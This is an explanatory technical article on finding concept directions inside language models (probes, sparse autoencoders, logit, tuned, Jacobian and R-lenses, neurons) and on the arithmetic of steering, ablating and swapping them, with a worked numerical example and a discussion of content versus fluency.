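# Swapping and removing concept directions in language models: what changes in the content and what stays fluent

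## Concepts, activations and fluent text: the background

Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that swapping the model's internal pattern for "spider" with its pattern for "ant" partway through the computation changed the continuation to "6".

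Swapping and removing concept directions are techniques from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and many human concepts (an animal, a country, a mood) seem to correspond to directions in the space of these lists. Researchers can strengthen, delete or swap such a direction while the model runs. Often the output is still grammatical, but its subject or conclusion has changed.

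### From tokens to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce text as long as an essay.

Current models are mostly transformers, a design that passes the text through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one list of numbers, an activation, for each token. At the first layer this list encodes little more than which token it is. Each layer then contributes in two ways. Its attention block moves information between positions, so that the activation at "is" can take in something from "spins webs". Its feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the activation at one position at a time. Both blocks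 add their output to what is already there:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. An edit to the residual stream can therefore affect every later component. Because the outputs are added together, the same vector also carries both grammar and subject matter.

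After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table of numbers with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. By construction, every token has a direction at this step, given by its row. The score for "8" is essentially the dot product of the final activation with the row for "8", so it increases as the activation moves further in that direction.

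### Why concepts might be directions

The linear representation hypothesis extends this picture to concepts and to the layers in between. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature *i* has its own direction *W*ᵢ and the activation is a weighted sum, *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where *x*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is present. A feature here is any property of the input, such as "mentions a spider" or "is a question". They argue that this format is natural for a network because most of its arithmetic consists of weighted sums, which can pick out a direction in one step.

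The idea of concept directions is older than transformers. In word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector, the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman". But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that results on such analogies depend heavily on the test. GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of them on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

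The choice of feature matters just as much. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to detect a property, could tell whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy. A probe for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose piece was on each square rather than by the piece's colour.

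Some features do not fit the linear description. The survey lists work finding that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle, and the numbers used in two-digit addition in a spiral. A circle lies in a plane, so moving along any single line soon leaves it. Some relations are not linear either. In two models, the link from a country to its capital took a linear form but the link from a company to its chief executive did not, apparently because country-capital pairs occur together more often in training text. These cases refute the strong hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, but not the weak one, that some are. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak hypothesis is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature it doesn't cover. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats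 the hypothesis as a family of claims.

According to the survey, the mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, but experiments find the clearest directions and the most effective interventions in intermediate layers. Nobody has explained this mismatch. The survey also notes that a probe shows only that a concept can be decoded from an activation. Testing whether the rest of the network uses that information takes an intervention. The spider edit is such an intervention, and it provides evidence of use for one model, one concept and one set of layers. Lee and colleagues want every claim about linear representation stated at that level of detail, which seems right.

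### More concepts than dimensions

A model's activation has far fewer dimensions than there are concepts worth representing. If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, the model could represent only as many concepts as the activation has dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model represents more concepts by using directions that are only almost at right angles, and it still works despite some overlap between them.

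Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks do learn to do this. In one experiment, networks had to compress 20 artificial features into 5 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning usually zero, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, at first in pairs pointing opposite ways. This overlap causes interference, where one active feature looks like the faint presence of several others. Sparsity limits the interference because few features are active at once. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much carries over to real ones.

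In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many features fit in a given number of dimensions. Suppose there are *m* possible features, of which at most *k* are active at once, each with strength no greater than 1. If the overlap between any two directions is below ε/*k*, the active features together change any one feature's readout by less than ε. Random directions achieve this once the number of dimensions is around *k*² log *m*. They prove that no arrangement can do much better with a linear readout. Because the required number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of *m*, doubling the dimensions with *k* fixed roughly squares the number of features that fit.

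The proof also distinguishes two vectors that are both called a concept's "direction" and may differ. One adds the feature to the activation, and the other, the probe vector, measures it. The probe for "cat" must be nearly orthogonal to the vector that writes "happy", but the vectors that write "cat" and "happy" may overlap a good deal. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee clean edits. The best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for inserting it, and deleting a direction also removes a little of every concept that overlaps with it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that, in practice, directions can drift from layer to layer and are rarely perfectly orthogonal.

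### Measuring content and fluency separately

Semantic content is what a text is about and what it asserts, such as its subject, answer or conclusion. Fluency is whether the text is grammatical and coherent, whatever it asserts. For example, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is 6" is fluent but false, since spiders have eight legs.

After a swap, content is easier to score than fluency because the experimenter can name the expected answer in advance. Replacing spider with ant should change the model's answer about the number of legs from "8" to "6". Almost any damage to the model might stop it from answering "8", so the specific answer "6" is better evidence that the swap worked. But a one-token answer can't show whether the model still writes fluently, which has to be measured separately on longer output.

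The commonest measure is perplexity. A language model scores the text token by token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Surprising content raises perplexity as well as bad form, so a low score is only a rough sign of natural text. The unedited model gives "6" a low probability after the sentence about webs, so a successful swap raises perplexity even though the grammar is correct. Text that repeats one phrase over and over can have very low perplexity.

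Grammaticality tests avoid the first of these problems. The BLiMP benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ slightly, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over", and a model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) note in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* that a model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. Since the pairs are short and already written, an edited model could keep its score and still write incoherent paragraphs.

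Human and language-model graders can judge whole passages, including whether one sentence follows from the last, but they find it hard to separate form from content. Mahowald and colleagues describe two related fallacies: taking good language as proof of good thinking, and taking bad thinking as proof of bad language. A grader prone to the second fallacy will mark down a well-formed paragraph because its conclusion is absurd, and swapping concepts tends to produce such paragraphs.

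The last approach compares the edited model with the unedited one on the same text and counts how often both rank the same next token highest. This takes little compute and needs no judge. But successful edits lower the score, since an edit that changes the content must cause disagreement wherever the content shows. A high average may also mean little, because almost any working model would predict many of the tokens. None of the four measures is enough alone, and the strength of a claim that an edit "preserved fluency" depends on the measure used.

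### Formal and functional competence

The distinction between content and fluency resembles one that cognitive scientists draw between formal and functional linguistic competence. Mahowald and colleagues define formal competence as knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns, such as knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", or that "a days" is wrong while "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which they divide into formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning. They argued that language models had nearly mastered formal competence in English but were patchy at functional competence. Models have since become much better at reasoning, but the distinction does not depend on their being worse at functional competence.

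The formal/functional distinction does not map exactly onto fluency and content, because meaning falls on both sides. Mahowald and colleagues treat the meanings of words, and how those meanings combine, as formal, and general conceptual knowledge as functional. For example, knowing that "spider" is a noun that can be the subject of "spins" is formal, while knowing that the animal has eight legs is functional. An edit to "spider" might affect either kind of knowledge.

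Evidence from the brain supports the distinction. A set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds to language whether people hear it, read it or produce it. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, scanned 52 people as they read sentences and strings of invented words under six sets of instructions. These areas, called the language network, responded to the sentences under all six. A second system, the multiple demand network, responded to both the sentences and the invented words when people had a task to perform.

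Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, studied logical reasoning with brain scans. Harder syllogisms activated the language network no more than easier ones, and working out a hidden rule for transforming lists of numbers activated it only slightly more than applying a known rule. They also tested two people with profound aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who performed at or near chance on tests of grammar. One worked out 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, in line with healthy controls. This pattern, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another, is called a dissociation.

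Hanna and colleagues cite critics of this conclusion who think the case for it relies too heavily on brain scans, and others who doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated at all. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* raises a sharper objection about which patients are tested. It argues that the patients who reason well have mostly lost grammar but can still match single words to pictures, while patients who have also lost word meaning do worse on reasoning tasks. Kean and colleagues reply to such findings that language areas lie close to areas for other kinds of thinking, so a stroke can easily damage both. That is a fair reply to a correlation between language loss and poor reasoning, but two patients is a small sample, and the deficits that matter most to their argument are grammatical.

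Other studies suggest a closer tie between language and thought. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* reports activity in language areas while native signers solved picture puzzles. *Brain function in language and associated networks* argues that when autistic children never acquire speech, their thought differs from ordinary thought by more than the absence of language. Kean and colleagues limit their claim to mature brains and allow that language may help people acquire concepts. The evidence that thought is separate from language is thus strongest for adults doing formal logic, and weaker for word meaning and development.

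Transformers are not designed with a separate region for language, but Mahowald and colleagues suggested that a separation might emerge through training. One way to look for it is to test whether editing a concept direction can change what a text concludes without harming the model's ability to write it. Convincing evidence would require the content to change as predicted beforehand, fluency to hold up on a measure that does not simply track content, and a matched control, an edit of equal size along an irrelevant direction, to leave the answer unchanged. Even that would show a dissociation in only one direction. Grammar might survive because it is more robust than reasoning, with more practice and redundancy, rather than because it uses different mechanisms. To rule out that explanation, researchers would also need an edit that damages the language and leaves the reasoning intact.

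## How the direction for a concept is found

To change a concept inside a model, researchers need a vector that represents it. They can compute this vector from example texts, learn it from unlabelled activations, or derive it from the model's vocabulary, and these methods can give very different directions for the same word. Much of the disagreement over the methods arises because a direction can predict that a concept is present without being the one the model uses.

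### Directions from labelled examples

The simplest recipe is a difference of means. A researcher collects texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, runs the model on both sets, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

*d* = mean(*h* with the concept) − mean(*h* without it)

Here *h* is an activation at one layer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, used 144 examples per concept. For "Golden Gate Bridge", half were answers that mentioned the bridge and half were ordinary answers. The weakness is that *d* contains every average difference between the two sets. In *AxBench*, GPT-4o mini wrote the examples with the concept and the model under study wrote those without it, so every vector may also contain differences in style between the two models.

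A linear probe gets its vector by learning to classify:

probability that the concept is present = sigmoid(*w* · *h*)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts *w* until the probabilities match the labels. A probe can ignore differences that don't help separate the two sets, but it will use any difference that does. Neither method tests whether the vector affects the model's later layers.

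*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists cases in which probes and other methods, including some causal ones, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a probe that succeeds on it has picked up information that was already in the input. The paper compares these misleading results to a 2009 brain-scanning study that used standard statistics and found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

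If adding the vector changes the output as expected, the vector can influence the model, although a large addition may act through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. A specific loss after removing the vector is stronger evidence that the model relies on it.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a difference of means or a probe, someone has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. Each dictionary entry has one vector for reading, *e*ᵢ, and another for writing, *d*ᵢ:

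*a*ᵢ = σ(*e*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

The function σ sets weak responses to zero, and *b*ᵢ is a learned offset. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of *h* that uses few nonzero *a*ᵢ. Researchers then label each entry, usually by giving a language model the texts that activate that entry. Using separate vectors to read and write a feature is consistent with the capacity proof of Garg and colleagues, in which the best vector for measuring a feature may differ from the one that adds it.

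The reconstruction loses information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that putting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. The labels are also limited, because they describe when an entry is active, and adding the entry's writing vector may have a different effect.

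Wu and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts at each of four layers. In the steering test, they added a multiple of each vector while the model answered unrelated instructions. A judge model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so incoherent text scored zero even if it expressed the concept strongly.

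The difference of means was among the best methods at detection, and it beat SAEs at both detection and steering, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and finetuning the model came second. The only vector that came close was a new kind that Wu and colleagues trained jointly to detect the concept and to produce text about it. Training a vector for detection alone evidently doesn't make it good at steering.

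The *AxBench* results cover two small models and one family of SAEs. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs gave the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions in code. *AxBench* tests whether a vector can add a new topic to an answer, which is a different task from replacing a concept the model is already reasoning with.

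### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Lenses provide a direction for every token in the vocabulary, with no example texts for each concept. The oldest, the logit lens, treats a middle layer as though it were the last one:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*h*))

*U* is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies just before using it. The direction for "spider" is then the spider row of *U* at every layer. This assumes that a concept keeps the same direction throughout the model, which nothing in a transformer guarantees. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that only the last layers have to line up with *U*, while earlier ones can rotate and mix the information freely. It cites work by Belrose and colleagues that found the logit lens unreliable in early layers and useless on some models, including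 BLOOM and OPT.

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was the tuned lens, which adds a learned matrix *A* and a learned constant vector *c* at each layer:

tuned lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*Ah* + *c*))

Training adjusts *A* and *c* so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction. The lens therefore learns to predict the answer from any information that helps, and may not show the intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from *c*, which is the same for every input.

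### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which the same Anthropic paper introduced, measures how a small change to an activation affects what the model says next or later. Let *h*(*t*) be the activation at some middle layer and position *t*, and let *z*(*t*′) be the activation after the last layer at position *t*′. Now add a small vector δ to *h*(*t*). The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions. If δ is small, the effect is close to linear:

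change in *z*(*t*′) ≈ [∂*z*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*)] δ

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a square table of derivatives. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in the *i*th number of *z* per unit change in the *j*th number of *h*. Positions before *t* don't change, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

This table is different for every prompt and pair of positions, so the next step is to average it:

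*J* = average of ∂*z*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*) over prompts, positions *t*, and positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

There is one such matrix per layer, and it converts a change at that layer into the typical change at the end of the model. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix converts this in turn into token scores, if one ignores the final rescaling:

change in scores ≈ *U J* δ

Each row of *UJ* belongs to one token and is that token's J-lens direction, *v*. The token's score changes by *v* · δ, so of all small pushes of a given length, the one along *v* raises it most on average. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, *v* = *J*ᵀ*u*, where *u* is the token's row of *U*. In other words, the J-lens takes the logit-lens direction and carries it back through an average of the later layers. To read an activation, the J-lens uses *J* in place of those layers:

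J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*Jh*))

If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens again.

Averaging the Jacobians over many texts separates a concept from its use in one context. In the sentence about the animal that spins webs, pushing the activation towards "spider" should make the model more likely to say "8", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would tie the spider pattern to the number. In most other texts, a spider has nothing to do with the next number, so the link to "8" fades in the average. The tendency to say "spider", immediately or later in the text, remains.

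The program runs the model on each prompt and stores the activations. It then adds up the first number in the final activation over all positions and uses backpropagation to find how this total depends on every earlier activation. Averaging the result over positions gives the first row of that prompt's matrix at every layer. The program repeats this for each of the other numbers, then averages the matrices over prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the reference code, like this procedure, sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. If all prompts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the directions. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations are atypical.

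Anthropic's researchers used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens but found that 10 were enough to beat the other two lenses. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their default version stops at the penultimate layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. Other choices, such as counting only the current position or holding attention patterns fixed, made little difference. The computation needs one backward pass per prompt for each number in the activation, but it only has to run once per model. *JLence*, an independent reproduction run on a laptop with small sets of text, took about 90 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 20 minutes for one with 9 billion.

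The derivation also shows two limits. The first is that *v* describes how later layers respond to a change in the activation, and the model itself may use a somewhat different vector to write the concept into its activations. For this reason, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) treats J-lens directions as covectors, which measure an activation. Anthropic's researchers also use them to write concepts into activations, and only experiments can show how well that works.

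The second limit comes from the averaging. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay similar across positions and contexts. If a direction raises a word's score in some contexts and lowers it in others, its effects can largely cancel out in the average, even if the model depends on it in both. The J-lens also covers only single-token concepts, so it has no direction for "photosynthesis".

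### The J-space and how large it is

There are more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so the J-lens directions overlap and together span the whole space. Any activation is some combination of them, usually in many ways, and it means nothing to say that an activation lies in their span. The Anthropic paper therefore restricts the combinations:

*h* = *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*v*ₖ + remainder, with every *c* ≥ 0

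The J-space is the set of points that can be written as a weighted sum of at most *k* directions with no remainder, where *k* is small. For other activations, a search algorithm called gradient pursuit picks up to *k* directions and weights that leave a small remainder. The resulting sum is the activation's J-space component. Each choice of *k* directions gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. It isn't a subspace, because the sum of two of its points can require up to 2*k* directions.

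Anthropic's researchers found about 25 J-lens directions meaningfully active at a time and usually set *k* no higher than that. The J-space component, which is the best description of an activation in that many words, never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance, though the share varied by layer. A larger *k* would raise that share, and the researchers call their choice of *k* somewhat arbitrary.

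They also tested how much the J-space part of a vector matters. For each concept, they took the activation just before the model's answer to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, which is a version of the difference of means. The J-space component, with *k* set to 16, made up a median of only 6–7% of this vector's variance. They then told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. While it did this, they swapped the item for another inside the model. Swapping with J-lens directions alone put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Using only the J-space components of the concept vectors did so in 59% of trials, and using the rest of those vectors, with an edit of the same size, did so in 5%.

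By this measure, most of a difference-of-means vector was irrelevant to what the model said. The test favours the J-lens, because its directions come from effects on the words a model produces. The other 93% of the vector may matter for tasks that don't end with the model naming the concept.

Belonging to the J-space is also different from ranking high in a J-lens readout. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared a concept's rank in the readout with its weight *c* in the sparse combination. The correlation was weak (0.24), and the weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. One likely reason is that when overlapping concepts such as "spider" and "spiders" both score well, a sparse combination may need only one of them. A zero weight therefore doesn't show that a concept is absent. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, distinguishes the J-space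 from the model's real working space, which researchers hope it approximates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, uses "J-space" differently, for the range of layers in which the lens works best.

### Which lens finds the directions a model uses

Anthropic's researchers compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, each requiring an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The six kinds were multi-step questions like the one about Mars, arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words, translation, and passages hinting at an unnamed idea. The J-lens ranked the intermediate concept higher than the other two lenses did on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on the multi-step questions and the hinting passages but large on the other four, and the tuned lens came last.

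They then tested the directions causally. For each lens, they ablated the intermediate concept by setting the activation's component along its direction to zero, and measured how far the output probabilities moved. On multi-step prompts, J-lens directions had about twice the effect of logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. Differences in edit size may explain part of this, because ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction, and that amount can vary by lens. In a second test, swapping one intermediate concept for another produced the answer implied by the new concept substantially more often with J-lens directions, in models of three sizes. Edit size explains this result less easily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in calling the logit and tuned lenses largely useless for interventions, since their directions also had measurable effects.

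The ranking reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest. The J-lens, whose directions had the largest causal effect, is worst through most of the model, behind even the logit lens.

The choice of lens matters more in some layers than in others. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the three lenses all give different readouts, and all are mostly noise. The J-lens shows abstract content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, and researchers apply most swaps in this band. In the first half of the band, the J-lens shows intermediate concepts that the logit lens misses. In the second half, the readouts of these two lenses converge, and in the last few layers of the model all three lenses show the next token.

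Results on smaller models are mixed. *JLence* tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In all four, the J-lens ranked "Paris" among the top 100 tokens many layers before the logit lens did. In the middle layers of the two larger models tested for this, the J-lens also matched the model's own next token more often than the logit lens, at 11% against 3% in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Anthropic found on Claude that the J-lens was the worse predictor. At 1.5 billion parameters, the logit lens did as well or better. An attempt to reproduce the J-lens on an older model also failed (*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*). The J-lens may have an advantage only in reasonably large models.

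### A different backward pass

The J-lens is noisy in early layers either because they hold no content it could read or because its estimate is poor there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* credits to Blank and colleagues (2026), argues for the second explanation. A Jacobian across many layers is a product of one Jacobian per layer, so errors can build up on the way back. The R-lens leaves the model's forward run alone and changes three rules in the backward calculation:

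- It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant.
- It treats the curved part of the MLP's activation function as a constant multiplier.
- Where an MLP multiplies two signals together, it gives each of them half the credit.

These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an output back to its causes. The R-lens found intermediate concepts more often than the J-lens in every model tested except the smallest model of each of two types, and the gap was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the biggest model. At the name "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 20.

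The ablation results matter more than a clearer readout, which could just be a better guess at the answer, as with the tuned lens. On 30 multi-step questions, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing J-lens or logit-lens directions in nearly all the models. When the researchers ablated only the first half of the layers, the same was true in all but two smaller models. This suggests that early layers hold usable concepts that the J-lens misses, though 30 questions is a small set. The R-lens lacks the J-lens's simple definition because its numbers are not true derivatives of the output.

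According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters, computes a matrix for each with relevance propagation, and combines the matrices using weights fitted to tasks with known intermediate concepts. Using those tasks brings back some dependence on labelled examples, which the J-lens had avoided.

### Neurons as ready-made directions

Another source of directions needs no fitting at all. Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons, units that compute one number each. A neuron multiplies its number by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream:

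MLP output = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + …

Each *w*ᵢ is a column of the block's last weight matrix, so anyone with the model's weights can look it up. It is by construction a direction the model writes, which may not be true of a probe's vector.

Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because many of them respond to unrelated inputs, which they attributed to superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples of these neurons, and attributes those in one early image model mainly to flaws in the architecture. Cammarata's colleagues then tested a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations in each run, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Earlier that year,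 *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had shown that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Sparsity in this sense therefore doesn't make a large model's computation short enough to read.

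Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons output rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to seemingly unrelated prompts about password-cracking software and the Gospels, but it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Their outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which is evidence against the idea that directions change a great deal through the model. But Shone and Dunlap interpret the output vectors with the J-lens, so their evidence is not independent of it.

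Neuron vectors also bear on whether learned directions are worth the trouble, the question *AxBench* raised. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neuron vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did. Neuron vectors were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so again the better detector was not clearly better for changing the model. Deleting a concept through its neurons is harder than steering with a single neuron, because making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

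## The arithmetic of swapping, adding and removing a direction

Editing a model with a concept direction takes a few lines of arithmetic. A program pauses the model at some layer, changes the activation and lets the remaining layers run. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, and a swap exchanges the strengths of two concepts. These edits don't change the model's weights, so the model returns to normal once the edits stop.

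### Activation addition

Steering took its present form in 2023, when Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, computed a direction from just two prompts. Earlier methods had mostly searched for a vector by optimisation or relied on labelled data. To make the model GPT-2-XL angrier, Turner and colleagues ran it on "Anger" and on "Calm", subtracted one activation from the other, and added a multiple of the result while the model continued a new prompt:

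*h*′ = *h* + *c* × (activation for "Anger" − activation for "Calm")

They chose the coefficient *c* and the layer by trial and error. Most of their measurements used a "weddings" vector, made from that word and a blank. At the best layer, more than 90% of continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" mentioned a wedding, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector cut perplexity by 12.5% on text about weddings and left it almost unchanged on other text. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence lowered perplexity on wedding text by about as much but raised it on other text by 13%, so the effect of steering was not just that of adding a word to the prompt.

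Turner and colleagues showed the most striking of three outputs for each example. Some vectors failed. A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 produced broken English, and a vector that made GPT-2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome did not work in Llama-13B. The successful edits were also large. At the strength that made GPT-2-XL's output angry, the added vector was nearly ten times as long as the original activation.

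### Three formulas and a worked example

In general, steering along a direction *v* with strength α is

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A negative α pushes away from the concept. Ablation chooses the amount so that nothing remains along *v*:

*h*′ = *h* − [(*h* · *v*) / (*v* · *v*)] *v*

The subtracted term is the projection of *h* onto *v*. A swap needs two directions, *v*ₛ for the source concept (say, spider) and *v*ₜ for the target (ant). It puts them side by side as the columns of a matrix *V* and works out how much of each the activation contains:

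*c* = *V*⁺*h*

*V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*. It gives the two coordinates, *c*ₛ and *c*ₜ, for which *c*ₛ*v*ₛ + *c*ₜ*v*ₜ comes as close as possible to *h*. The function σ exchanges the coordinates, and the swap writes the difference back:

*h*′ = *h* + α*V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

With α = 1 this is a plain exchange, and a larger α exaggerates it.

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, with *v*ₛ = (1, 0, 0) and *v*ₜ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number stands for everything else the activation represents. The activation *h* = (2.6, 0.8, 3) equals 2*v*ₛ + 1*v*ₜ + (0, 0, 3), so its coordinates along *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ are 2 and 1. Swapping them gives 1*v*ₛ + 2*v*ₜ + (0, 0, 3), which is (2.2, 1.6, 3).

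| Edit | Result | Length | Dot product with spider | Dot product with ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8, 3) | 4.05 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Steer towards ant, α = 2 | (3.8, 2.4, 3) | 5.40 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Ablate spider | (0, 0.8, 3) | 3.10 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Swap, α = 1 | (2.2, 1.6, 3) | 4.05 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Swap, α = 2 | (1.8, 2.4, 3) | 4.24 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Every edit leaves the third number unchanged, so one might hope that the text stays fluent. The last two columns show how overlapping directions interfere. Ablating spider cuts the dot product with ant from 2.2 to 0.64, and steering towards ant also strengthens spider. *J-Comm* (2026), which uses J-lens directions to pass information between models, notes that they overlap too. The swap handles overlap better because the pseudoinverse accounts for it. The dot products of 2.6 and 2.2 make spider and ant look almost equally strong, but the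 pseudoinverse gives their coordinates as 2 and 1.

Multiplying out the swap formula gives a simpler version:

*h*′ = *h* + α(*c*ₛ − *c*ₜ)(*v*ₜ − *v*ₛ)

A swap is therefore steering along the difference between two directions, with a strength that depends on the activation. If the source is weak, the swap does little. If the first number had been 1.6, both coordinates would have been 1, and the swap would have changed nothing at any α. If ant had been the stronger concept, the swap would have pushed the activation towards spider.

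This fits a pattern in Anthropic's J-lens paper, where swaps tended to fail when the source concept had a low loading, meaning its direction was only faintly present before the swap. Raising α from 1 to 2 increased successes from 76 to 101 out of 192. A larger α helps when the swap moves the activation in the right direction but not far enough, but it can't help when the two coordinates are equal.

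If the two directions are equally long, a swap at α = 1 is a reflection and doesn't change the activation's length. J-lens directions vary in length unless researchers rescale them, so in practice swaps change the activation's length somewhat.

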